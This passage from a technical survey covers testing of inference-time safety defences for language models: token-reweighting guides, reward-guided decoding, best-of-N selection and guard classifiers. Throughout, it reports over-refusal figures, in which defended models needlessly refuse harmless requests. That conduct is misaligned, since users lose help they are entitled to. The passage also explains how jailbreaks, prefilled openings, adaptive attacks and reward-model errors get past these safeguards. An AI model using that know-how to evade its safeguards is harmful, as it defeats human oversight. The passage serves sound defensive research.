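A small guide may misinterpret requests that the base model can interpret, such as those in a rare language or an elaborate disguise. In SecDecoding, the steering strength depends only on the disagreement between the two small models. If neither detects the harm, d stays near zero and the guide switches off, even if that is where the base model most needs it.

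Wang, Liu and colleagues' guide worked well overall, but unevenly. To show the guide's effect, they used large models without safety alignment, including Llama 3 versions from which others had removed it. Averaged over seven jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 8% on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 and from 90% to 12% on Llama 3 70B. The highest remaining rates were 28% and 26%, both for attacks that wrap the request in a story or another task. In the same test, SafeDecoding cut the average from 63% to 3% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 90% to 71% on Llama 3 70B. A defense's success on a small model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a larger one from the same family.

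One difficulty is that the steering signal is relative. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on secure code generation, points out that a difference between two models does not show whether the expert is confident. If a small expert gives one token a probability of 0.02 and its untuned counterpart gives it 0.001, the ratio is 20. The ratio is also 20 if they give another token 0.90 and 0.045. Both tokens get the same boost at a given strength, although the first token's probabilities may be little more than noise.

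A guide that is less confident than the base model can also reverse a correct decision. In the next example, each model would refuse a harmful request if run alone with greedy decoding.

| | Refuse | Comply | Another opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expert | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| SafeDecoding's rule at strength 3 | −0.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The combined system switches from refusing to complying at any strength above about 1.4. At strength 3, a token gets a negative value if the expert gives it less than two-thirds of the probability the base model does, even if the token starts a good refusal. The system would still have refused if the expert had given the missing probability to a different refusing word. A tester should look for harmful requests on which the expert's refusal gap is smaller than the base model's, because raising the strength makes the system's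 responses to those requests worse.

Weak guides also make the larger model less useful. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng used a 1.1-billion-parameter expert in SafeDecoding's rule, a low strength gave too little protection and a high strength severely damaged the larger model's arithmetic. Switching by match ratio reduced the damage, but the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on arithmetic word problems still fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Their guide was also less effective against some jailbreaks on Vicuna, which they attribute to a difference in conversational style. Like KL divergence, the match ratio cannot distinguish disagreement about style from disagreement about safety.

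Stronger steering can hide the disagreement that triggers the switch to the more protective mode. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng raised the steering strength in the shared-pool mode from 0.4 to 0.6, the success rate of 20-token prefilled attacks rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the combined system agreed with the guide more often, so the match ratio stayed high and the system remained in its less protective mode. Success rates for the other two attacks in that test fell from 4% to 2%, so no single strength was best against all three.

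### How strength trades harm for over-refusal

A guide strong enough to make the model refuse a disguised harmful request may also make it refuse a harmless one on a sensitive subject. The table applies SafeDecoding's rule to three requests. Each response can open only with a refusal or an answer, and both openings are in the candidate pool.

| Request | Base model refuses | Expert refuses | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
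|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised and harmful | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Sensitive but harmless | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Everyday | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under greedy decoding, the system refuses when the value exceeds 0.5. At strength 1 it answers all three requests, at strength 2 it refuses only the harmful one, and at strength 3 it refuses the sensitive one as well. The useful range of strengths is from 1.5 to about 2.7. The everyday request shows no sign of over-refusal at any strength, because the models agree on it. A general benchmark consists mostly of such requests, so a stable score on one is poor evidence about over-refusal.

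How a system converts these values into probabilities also matters. Dividing each value by the total gives a refusal a probability of 0.95 for the harmful request at strength 3. Wang, Zhu and Cheng mention applying softmax instead. In a pool of five where the other three values are near zero, softmax would give the refusal a probability of only 0.39. Greedy decoding would choose the refusal either way, so a tester has to use the deployed system's sampling settings to see the difference.

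XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is better suited to measuring false refusals. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used it to test Llama 2 7B. When a model judged the responses, the false refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 28.4% under SafeDecoding and to 20.8% under their own method. When they used a phrase list to identify refusals instead, the rate under SafeDecoding rose from 26.8% to 65.6%. The gap between 28.4% and 65.6% suggests that many responses contained an apology or a warning but still answered the question.

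Lowering the guide's strength does not always reduce over-refusal. Chawla and colleagues varied the guide's share of the mixture, and needless refusals on one benchmark stayed at about 20%. Their rule averages the two models and cannot go beyond the guide, so the guide's tendency to refuse set the limit on needless refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised false refusals on XSTest from 5.6% to 40.0%. A less cautious guide would reduce over-refusal more than a lower strength would.

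In a control test, the system still refused roughly 25% to 52% of harmful requests after the safety-aligned guide was replaced with its unaligned counterpart. Generating several drafts and choosing among them had therefore produced about half the gain. Without this control, a tester could wrongly attribute that half to the guide.

### A comparison across eight models

In October 2026, Lee, Yang and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their own defence, LADE, in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. LADE reads the base model's probabilities for 500 possible first tokens, without reweighting them, and blocks the request if the pattern resembles those of known harmful requests.

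They report that SafeDecoding raised Qwen2 7B's harmful compliance from 13.00 to 78.33. These figures are average counts over three sets of 520, 300 and 313 requests, not percentages. In total, the model answered 39 of 1,133 harmful requests without the guide and 235 with it, a rise from 3.4% to 20.7%. The next table converts the counts for all eight models in the same way. There were also 1,749 harmless requests. None of the harmful requests used a jailbreak.

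| Base model | Harmful requests answered, before and after SafeDecoding | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.9% and 0.7% | 1.6% and 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% and 0.5% | 1.1% and 5.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% and 60.7% | 0.5% and 4.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7% and 2.6% | 2.1% and 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% and 46.7% | 1.9% and 1.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.2% and 14.6% | 8.6% and 3.1% |
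| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% and 15.6% | 3.1% and 9.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.4% and 20.7% | 3.9% and 34.5% |

Harmful compliance rose on five of the eight models. On Qwen2 7B, both harmful compliance and over-refusal rose. Yet against five jailbreaks, SafeDecoding cut the same model's harmful answers from 103 to 47 out of 304. A test that used only jailbreaks would have missed the worse results on direct requests.

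Some of these figures call for caution. Without any defence, Llama 2 7B answered 102 of the 520 AdvBench requests and Llama 3 8B answered 316. Xu and colleagues recorded no successes for the same Llama 2 model on requests from AdvBench, and Zhao and colleagues found rates close to zero for its larger versions. The studies may have used different prompts or conversation formats. SafeDecoding's counts for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B are also identical on two of the three harmful sets (57 and 27), which is odd for two different models.

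The over-refusal figure of 65.8% for Llama 2 7B also looks too high. It includes 223 refusals on 500 arithmetic problems, but Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that SafeDecoding lowered the model's score on the same benchmark only from 15.9% to 14.6%. Lee and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase list that includes ordinary words such as "legally" and "creativity". Three other judges agreed with the list on 94% to 95% of 3,498 responses, but that sample is only as large as two of the runs in the comparison.

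The direction of the Qwen2 result is more credible than its size. SafeDecoding needs a new expert for every base model, and a poorly trained expert could cause the reversal shown earlier, in which two models that would each refuse a request comply when combined. Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation. An operator who adopts the method for a new model should test it on direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests before and after adding the guide.

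### Steering internal activations instead

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, and it needs no second model during generation. Its side effects are a useful comparison for guides that reweight tokens, because in both cases the operator changes one behaviour and hopes the others stay the same.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering that reduces over-refusal. Across five methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the steered models answered more harmless requests, kept their general abilities and largely continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. However, jailbreaks became substantially more successful, even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals. Because this steering pushes the model towards complying, the results don't show that adding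 safety by reweighting tokens weakens resistance to attacks.

An operator who lowers a reweighting guide's strength after complaints about needless refusals may make jailbreaks easier without seeing any change on plainly harmful requests. The operator should therefore rerun the jailbreak tests after every such change.

Steering for other purposes can also affect safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering for a range of behaviours typically changed the success rate of plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, steering for some behaviours often raised the success rate by more than 30 points. The rate changed more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, although the larger models started from lower rates.

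### Tests against an attacker who knows the guide

Most evidence for these guides comes from their inventors' tests against attacks taken from earlier work. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and proposed choosing the steering strength and the number of steered tokens at random. However, an attacker who can retry a request would eventually get a weak setting.

| Defence | Attacks in its evaluation | Adaptive test |
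|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Six existing jailbreaks | None reported |
| SecDecoding | Seven existing jailbreaks | None reported |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Three existing jailbreaks and prefilled openings | None reported |
| SafeThinker | Five existing jailbreaks and prefilled openings | None reported |
| AlignBeam | Standard sets of harmful requests, some disguised | Explicitly out of scope |
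| LADE | Five existing jailbreaks | Blocked 24 of 50 prompts, down from all 50 |

Prefilled openings come closest to an adaptive attack on SafeDecoding, and they removed nearly all of its benefit. SafeThinker resisted them better, reducing their success rate on Llama 3 8B from 69–82% to 3–6%. The expert alone reduced it to 0.6% but was weaker against some of the jailbreaks, which succeeded up to 6.6% of the time. SafeThinker's classifier often judged prefilled attacks harmless, so Fang and colleagues send even apparently safe requests to the expert.

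AlignBeam's results show how much an easy test can overstate a guide's effectiveness. Across five models, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate from 38% to 92% on AdvBench, but only from 19.5% to 21.0% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests. On a finance model, the refusal rate for the disguised requests fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this drop to a change in wording that their phrase list missed, but the safety score from their judge model also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

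Lee and colleagues tested LADE against a simulated attacker who knew every component of the defence and could compute how each change to the prompt affected it. The attack searched for prompts that would both pass LADE and draw a harmful response from Llama 3 8B. LADE's detection rate fell from 100% to 48%. In a second experiment, it fell to 24%, but only to 48% when the researchers had added examples of earlier evasions to LADE's reference set. These rates do not measure attack success, because the model may still refuse a prompt that passes LADE.

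Lee and colleagues argue that LADE is harder to evade than a separate classifier because it uses the probabilities of the model under attack, so the adversary has to change that model's first-token distribution without losing the harmful answer. With a reweighting guide, the attack has to succeed against both models together. This is easier if the guide is a copy of the base model, because the two probably share many blind spots. An adaptive test should therefore optimise the attack against the combined system, with the guidance strength, token pool and stopping point used in deployment.

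## Testing guides that score text with a reward model

Most guides in the previous section were language models, whose probabilities served as scores. A guide can instead be a reward model, whose scores can steer each token or choose among complete drafts. Both uses favour high-scoring text, including harmful text that the reward model has overrated. A tester therefore has to search for that text as well as for requests that the base model answers.

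### Scoring each token

Reward-guided decoding applies the general steering rule with the reward as the score. For each candidate token, the system computes

value(token) = log p_base(token) + strength × reward(text so far + token)

For each candidate token, the decoder multiplies the reward by a chosen strength and adds the result to the base model's log-probability. It then takes the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentials of the totals. Suppose the base model would comply with a harmful request with probability 0.90 and refuse with probability 0.10. If the refusing opening earns a reward 3 points higher than the complying one, a strength of 1 raises the probability of refusing to 0.69. If a disguise in the prompt narrows the difference to 0.5 points, the probability rises only to 0.15. Rewards have no standard scale, so an operator who replaces the reward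 model has to set the strength again and repeat the tests.

Reward models usually learn from complete responses, but when they guide generation they must score unfinished ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe the score of a partial response as a workable but theoretically imperfect substitute. An opening that looks harmless may therefore get a high reward whatever follows it.

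*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a safety reward to protect models that read both images and text. Against text-based jailbreaks on the open model LLaVA-1.6, it reports an attack success rate 57.82% lower than with no defence and 16.78% lower than with the best earlier defence. These figures appear to be percentage points. Usefulness barely changed, but LLaVA-1.6 took 4.9 seconds per response instead of 3.5, and another model took more than twice as long. The attacks came from fixed datasets, and none targeted the defence.

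Liu and colleagues reported less favourable results for Immune when they compared it with their own contrastive decoding method. Their tests paired harmless-looking questions with images that made them dangerous. LLaVA-1.6 handled 2.17% of the unsafe conversations correctly with Immune and 2.50% without it. Immune also raised the model's needless refusals on a separate benchmark from 7.33% to 10.67%. Both measures improved on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. However, Liu and colleagues describe Immune as retrieving stored safety examples to guide the response, not as scoring tokens with a reward model. They may have tested a different version, so their results are weak evidence about reward-guided decoding. A tester should still check for dangers that only the image reveals, because text-based jailbreaks do not cover them.

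Longer conversations pose a similar difficulty. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five defences, including Immune, on three-turn dialogues in which a harmful aim either emerged gradually or appeared early and was no longer visible in later turns. The defences prevented some failures but not all.

### Accumulating risk over a response

A single alarming word can have a low safety score in a harmless answer, such as "kill" in instructions for stopping a computer process. SEAT, which Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, averages the risk over many tokens before it refuses. The system develops four drafts in parallel. At each position, a reward model with 1 billion parameters scores all the likely next tokens in one pass, and the system adds up the probability of each token multiplied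 by its estimated chance of being unsafe. The running risk is then

new risk = 0.8 × old risk + 0.2 × risk at this position

If the running risk is 0.10, one position with a risk of 0.90 raises it only to 0.26, while ten such positions in a row raise it to 0.81. The system converts this risk into a safety score, partly by comparing the drafts with each other. It refuses if all four drafts score below a threshold, and otherwise returns the safest draft.

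When SEAT defended Vicuna 7B, four jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 6% of the time. SEAT refused 3% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 9% of those in OR-Bench, a similar test set. SafeDecoding blocked the jailbreaks about as well but refused 62% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 100% of those in OR-Bench. Tan and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase list, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng found can greatly overstate SafeDecoding's false refusals. Tan and colleagues also don't report how often the undefended models refused harmless requests.

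Most of the protection seems to come from the option to refuse. When Tan and colleagues removed that option together with the smoothing and the absolute measure of risk, the jailbreaks succeeded 64% to 82% of the time. They also generated four complete drafts and returned the one that the same reward model scored highest, and the jailbreaks then succeeded 72% to 92% of the time. Even a perfect scorer would have had trouble, because if each draft has a 90% chance of being harmful, all four are harmful 66% of the time, leaving no safe draft to choose.

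The refusal threshold therefore needs careful testing. Tan and colleagues checked it on 100 jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless requests from datasets they had not used before.

| Safety threshold | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.75 (default) | 5% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 38% |

Shifting the threshold by 0.05 in either direction roughly triples or quadruples one of the two error rates. An adversary who gets the reward model to score harmful text as slightly safer has much the same effect as an operator who lowers the threshold.

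Tan and colleagues also prove that accumulating risk gives a tighter upper bound on attack success than checking one token at a time. But the bound provides no guarantee at their own settings, so the evidence for SEAT comes from the experiments. The average risk they measured on harmless but sensitive prompts was 0.43. At that average, the formula for limiting false refusals to 5% requires a risk threshold above 1.2, but risk cannot exceed 1.

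A weakness of those experiments is that their main judge, Llama Guard 1B, comes from the same family of safety models as the reward model, so both may miss the same harmful responses. Tan and colleagues partly address this by using two unrelated judges, and the improvements were also large by those measures. They did not test an attack designed for SEAT, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may exploit its fixed threshold.

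The average response time rose from 22.8 to 31.4 seconds on ordinary requests. It fell slightly on harmful requests, probably because a refusal ends the response early.

### Why selection finds the scorer's mistakes

Best-of-N selection draws N complete drafts from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 1% of drafts are harmful but the reward model wrongly scores them above all the others. The system then returns a harmful draft whenever the N drafts include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 1% for a single draft, about 15% for 16 and about 63% for 100. The reward model's accuracy is 99% throughout, but drawing more drafts makes it more likely that they include one it misjudges.

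In the same example, quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Suppose all possible drafts are ranked by reward from 0 to 1, and each draft's true quality equals its rank, except that the harmful drafts in the top hundredth have a quality of 0. The average quality of the selected draft is then N ÷ (N + 1) × 0.99^(N + 1).

| Drafts | Average rank by reward | Average true quality | Chance of a harmful choice |
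|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 9.6% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 63.4% |

The reward improves steadily as drafts are added, so an operator who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop. Measuring true quality would lead the operator to choose about ten drafts, although the chance of harm rises from the second draft onwards. Going from 4 drafts to 10 adds 0.05 to the average quality and more than doubles the chance of selecting a harmful draft, so a safety test has to report harmful selections separately from average quality.

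An adversary can also use a prompt to raise the share of harmful, overrated drafts above 1%. If the share rises to 10%, the chance of a harmful choice with 16 drafts is 81%.

Best-of-N is easier to test in one respect, because it can return only what the base model drafts. If a fraction h of the drafts for a request is harmful, the chance of returning a harmful one is at most 1 − (1 − h)^N, however bad the reward model is. The tester can estimate h by judging drafts without any selection. For each request, ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 drafts, none of them harmful. Token-by-token guidance has no such simple limit, because the reward model influences every token and can gradually steer the base model into text that it would almost never have drafted alone.

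### Reward hacking without training

Researchers call this decline in true quality "reward hacking", a term more familiar from training, where a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies the version that needs no training. The paper compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

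They prove that, for best-of-N and some related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection grows stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the theorem doesn't imply that every system gets worse with more drafts. In practice, anyone searching for the best setting doesn't need to check for several separate peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues produced the effect under controlled conditions by generating 60,000 responses to one prompt and altering the rewards to be wrong only at the top of the range. When the errors were confined to the top 5% of responses, a tuned form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more drafts. They also saw true reward rise and then fall in some runs with small reward models trained on partly mislabelled preferences, using a larger reward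 model's scores as the "true" reward.

Their main correction is soft best-of-N, which chooses each draft with probability proportional to exp(strength × reward) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example above, with 16 drafts and a strength of 5, this would cut the chance of a harmful choice from 15% to about 4%, with an average quality of about 0.75. Taking the highest-scoring of four drafts does equally well on both measures and generates only a quarter as many drafts, so an operator should compare any correction with drawing fewer drafts.

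Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of drafts from a Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a single setting. A separate procedure, HedgeTune, finds the best setting for each method. It requires a set of responses with both the reward and a trusted score, such as ratings from a more expensive judge. The setting suits the prompts in that set, but an adversary can send prompts on which the reward model errs more often.

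Another correction penalizes unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-N, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where the prediction is poor, the system treats the reward as uncertain and subtracts a penalty from it. With this penalty, performance kept improving as the number of drafts grew, while performance with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. The penalty should work best against strange text that happens to score well. A harmful answer in ordinary prose might not be unusual enough to be penalized.

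The problem extends beyond text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot control systems selected actions with overoptimistic scores more often as the number of candidates grew. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single selection strength gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest rule violations under every type of scoring error.

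### When the base model and the reward model both fail

A reward model that scores a text wrongly does little damage until the base model writes that text. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested both models on the same adversarial requests and sorted the failures into three types. The last column below applies this scheme to a system that selects among drafts.

| Base model | Reward model | Consequence for selection among drafts |
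|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Prefers a harmful response to a safe one | No harm yet, but a jailbreak that changes the drafts would expose the error |
| Writes a harmful response | Gives it a low score | Selection helps if another draft is safe or the system can refuse |
| Writes a harmful response | Gives it a high score | The system is likely to return the harmful response |

A third model wrote the requests, along with a harmful and a safe response to each for the reward model to compare. It focused on the kinds of request that had already caused failures. The search found failures in 63.5% of attempts on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Liang and colleagues do not say how many failures were of each type, so the figure does not measure how often the two models failed together.

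To fix the errors, the researchers first retrained the reward model on them, then used the corrected rewards to retrain the base model. A second search found failures in only 4.3% of attempts.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: safe responses on HarmBench | 75% | 95% |
| Base model: harmless XSTest requests refused | 7% | 10% |
| Reward model: average safety accuracy on RewardBench | 93.2% | 97.6% |
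| Reward model: accuracy on its hardest safety subset | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Reward model: accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer | 95.2% | 93.4% |

Correcting the reward model appears to have mattered. When Liang and colleagues retrained only the base model, using 3,000 adversarial prompts and the original rewards, it reached 86% on HarmBench. The full procedure, which also corrects the reward model, reached 91% with 2,000 examples.

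ARES used the reward model to train the base model, so these results apply only indirectly to a system that selects drafts at run time. The reward model's accuracy is more relevant to such a system, and even at 97.6%, a search over many drafts can select one that the reward model scores wrongly. The 4.3% also comes from the same kind of search that supplied the repair data. ARES covers single-turn text and was not designed to defend against optimised suffixes, so the repaired system needs testing with unrelated attacks.

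### Finding a reward model's errors by steering

Pathmanathan and Huang use reward-guided decoding to search for a reward model's errors. They start with a model trained to write good responses and steer it towards low rewards. If the text remains good but scores below a bad response, the reward model has made an error. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a model on reversed preferences and steer it towards high rewards. Because each base model's training keeps its text good or bad while the steering changes the score, the search doesn't need a prior theory of what causes the reward model's errors.

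The search was tested on two safety datasets with reward models built from Mistral 7B. Two other language models checked whether the altered responses were still good or bad. The search found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known attributes. It was only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding overrated bad responses, which are the greater danger in a safety guide, so a tester should use several search methods to find them.

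To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants of the 5% of training examples they considered most influential, kept the variants that the model misjudged, and retrained it with the correct preferences. The retrained model generally withstood padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings better, while keeping its accuracy on unaltered responses and the quality of best-of-N output. Those alterations are fairly simple, so an operator should also repeat the original search on the repaired model, as Liang and colleagues did.

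An adversary with a copy of the reward model could run the same kind of search. Keeping the reward model private makes this harder, although an adversary may be able to approximate it through reward stealing.

### What more computation gives an attacker

The mathematics of best-of-N also describes an attacker who tries many prompts and keeps the most successful. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat a jailbreak as an alignment problem in which the attacker's reward favours unsafe responses. They prove a bound on how far such a search falls short of an optimal jailbreak, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

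According to *LIAR* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the bound also depends on the KL divergence between the optimal source of adversarial prompts and the source the attacker starts with. An attacker whose first guesses are far from the best ones needs more samples. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal jailbreak succeeds against a given model, or give the number of attempts a particular request will take. It does imply that an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts may exceed the success rate measured with ten. A tester should plot success against the number of attempts and state the number at which the test stopped.

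Beetham and colleagues also define the Safety-Net, a measure of how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks. It depends on how the reward behind the model's safety training differs from the attacker's. If the two rewards were identical, the Safety-Net would be zero, because the training would have taught the model exactly what the attacker wanted. *LIAR* derives an upper bound on the Safety-Net and treats a higher bound as better for the aligned model. But an upper bound only limits how much protection a model could have, so a high value does not guarantee any protection and cannot replace an attack test.

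## Testing guard models placed around a base model

A guard model is an all-or-nothing guide, like the hard block in the general steering rule. Changing the guide strength has no effect on it, so the operator's main control is the threshold at which the guard blocks. The tester looks for requests where the base model writes harmful text and the guard lets it through. The two models often interpret these requests differently.

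### What each type of guard sees

An input guard reads the prompt before the base model runs. It is fast and saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but it has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output guard reads only the response, either once it is complete or in pieces as the base model writes it. An exchange guard reads both the prompt and the response, so it can interpret an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt.

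A guard model that reads only the prompt can miss many attacks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 2 on adversarial prompts that an automated tool had produced against Llama 3 70B. The guard missed 28.4% of them.

The chance that a user receives harmful text also depends on what the system does after a block. Suppose that a jailbreak makes 90% of the base model's drafts harmful, and that the guard misses 10% of harmful drafts and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If a block ends the exchange, the user receives harmful text with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the system redraws until a draft passes, the probability is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10 × 0.98), or about 0.48. This assumes that the guard's misses vary randomly from draft to draft. A user can produce the same effect by resubmitting blocked requests.

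### Thresholds, scores and base rates

Lowering a guard's threshold makes it flag more harmful text but also more harmless text. Most benchmarks combine the two effects in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful text that the guard flags) and precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful). In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared guards on nine benchmarks, including their own RealGuard. The scores below are averages weighted by benchmark size.

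| Guard | F1 on requests | F1 on responses | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.80 | 65.10 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.50 | 64.43 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.46 | 81.27 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83.72 | 79.06 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 80.98 | 80.98 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard 8B | 82.82 | 81.60 | 57 ms |

Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than its smaller predecessor, so an operator cannot assume that a newer version is better. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each decision, which causes its delay. RealGuard does the same kind of reasoning in its internal activations and writes an explanation only when an auditor asks for one.

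An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard's errors are mostly missed harmful text or mostly false alarms. A guard could score 65.5 by catching half of the harmful text, with about 95% of its flags correct, or by catching 95% of the harmful text, with only about half of its flags correct. The first guard would miss far too much on a dangerous subject, and the second would raise an unacceptable number of false alarms in a general chatbot.

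The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model, which has a middle label for borderline text. The strict setting counts that label as unsafe, and the loose setting counts it as safe. The loose setting did better on requests and worse on responses, so an operator who uses one guard in both positions needs a separate threshold for each.

F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators judged only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, it would flag 243 correctly and about 487 wrongly. Its F1 score would be about 49 on these posts and 92 on a test set that was half harmful, even though its error rates are the same on both. A tester should therefore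 report the two error rates separately and estimate false alarms from real traffic.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, argues that recall is the critical measure because missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for the most dangerous subjects, but recall does not count false alarms. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead. *Safety-Flag* (2026) describes a moderator with few false alarms that allowed an exclusionary statement, apparently because the statement contained no slur.

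Artificial Analysis checks for both errors with a set similar to XSTest, made up of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and measures each guard's delay on the same class of hardware. It produced the benchmark with Nvidia, which publishes its own guard models, so operators choosing between guards should rerun the comparison on their own data.

### Why a guard and a base model read the same text differently

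Many systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, and a guard's verdict can change when it reads them too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this on more than 6,000 harmful queries and on responses from eight language models. The guards changed some verdicts on both safe and unsafe queries. The number of documents made little difference, but documents closely related to the query made the problem worse. Two general-purpose remedies helped only slightly. A guard that scored well on isolated prompts therefore still needs testing with the documents and system instructions it will receive in use.

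Language is a second source of disagreement, as it is for small reweighting guides. According to a comparison in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages and Nvidia's Nemotron Guard v3 supports nine, but they share only six. Llama Guard 3 lacks Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, while Nemotron Guard lacks Italian and Portuguese. Published tests may not measure the effects of these gaps, since Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, found that most safety tests still centre on English and other languages with plentiful data.

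A guard's list of harms may also be narrower than the operator's. The policy of ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, covers four types of harm. *Safety-Flag* found that ShieldGemma misses most of the harms in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset that defines harm more broadly. These misses result more from the policy than from poor classification, and lowering the guard's threshold is an inefficient way to fix them.

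It is difficult for a single guard model to cover many kinds of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 32,460 samples in 15 harm categories and found that different categories need different decision boundaries, which interfere with each other in a single guard. They instead routed each request to a specialised guard, which improved detection, but the router can choose the wrong one. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guards and also found that each was stronger in some domains than in others. A guard's average score can therefore hide a category in which it barely works.

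Threats with new formats and subjects also appear after a guard is deployed. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed a 1.7-billion-parameter guard trained on about 200,000 records in March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that monitoring over the next three months found threats the guard had missed. The researchers selected six for study, three with an unfamiliar form and three with unfamiliar content. Because a guard's test results can go out of date, its operator has to keep sampling the traffic it passes.

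Finally, the base model may be more capable than the guard. A tester can measure this difference without harmful text by giving both models harmless passages in various languages and formats and asking simple questions about them. Where the base model answers correctly and the guard does not, a "safe" verdict from the guard is weak evidence that the text is safe.

### Letting the guard read drafts from a small model

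Cai and colleagues tried to give an input guard some of the information a response would provide, without waiting for the large model to write one. Their system sends the prompt to a very small model, which writes 20 drafts. Llama Guard 2 reads the prompt with each draft, and the system blocks the request if more than 15% of the drafts (at least four) are unsafe. It also counts a refusal by the small model as a sign of danger. The large model runs only if the prompt passes, and the user never sees the drafts.

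The design relies on jailbreaks transferring between models. For it to work, an attack that succeeds on a 70-billion-parameter model only has to make a 125-million-parameter model produce unsafe drafts more often than harmless prompts do, not every time. The number of unsafe drafts needed to trigger a block then acts as a second threshold. The next table assumes that each draft is flagged independently.

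| Chance that a draft is flagged | Request blocked if one draft is flagged | Request blocked if four are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% |
| 40% | Nearly 100% | 98% |

If the first row represents harmless prompts, blocking on one flagged draft would refuse nearly a fifth of them. Requiring four flagged drafts almost eliminates those refusals but misses most attacks that transfer only weakly.

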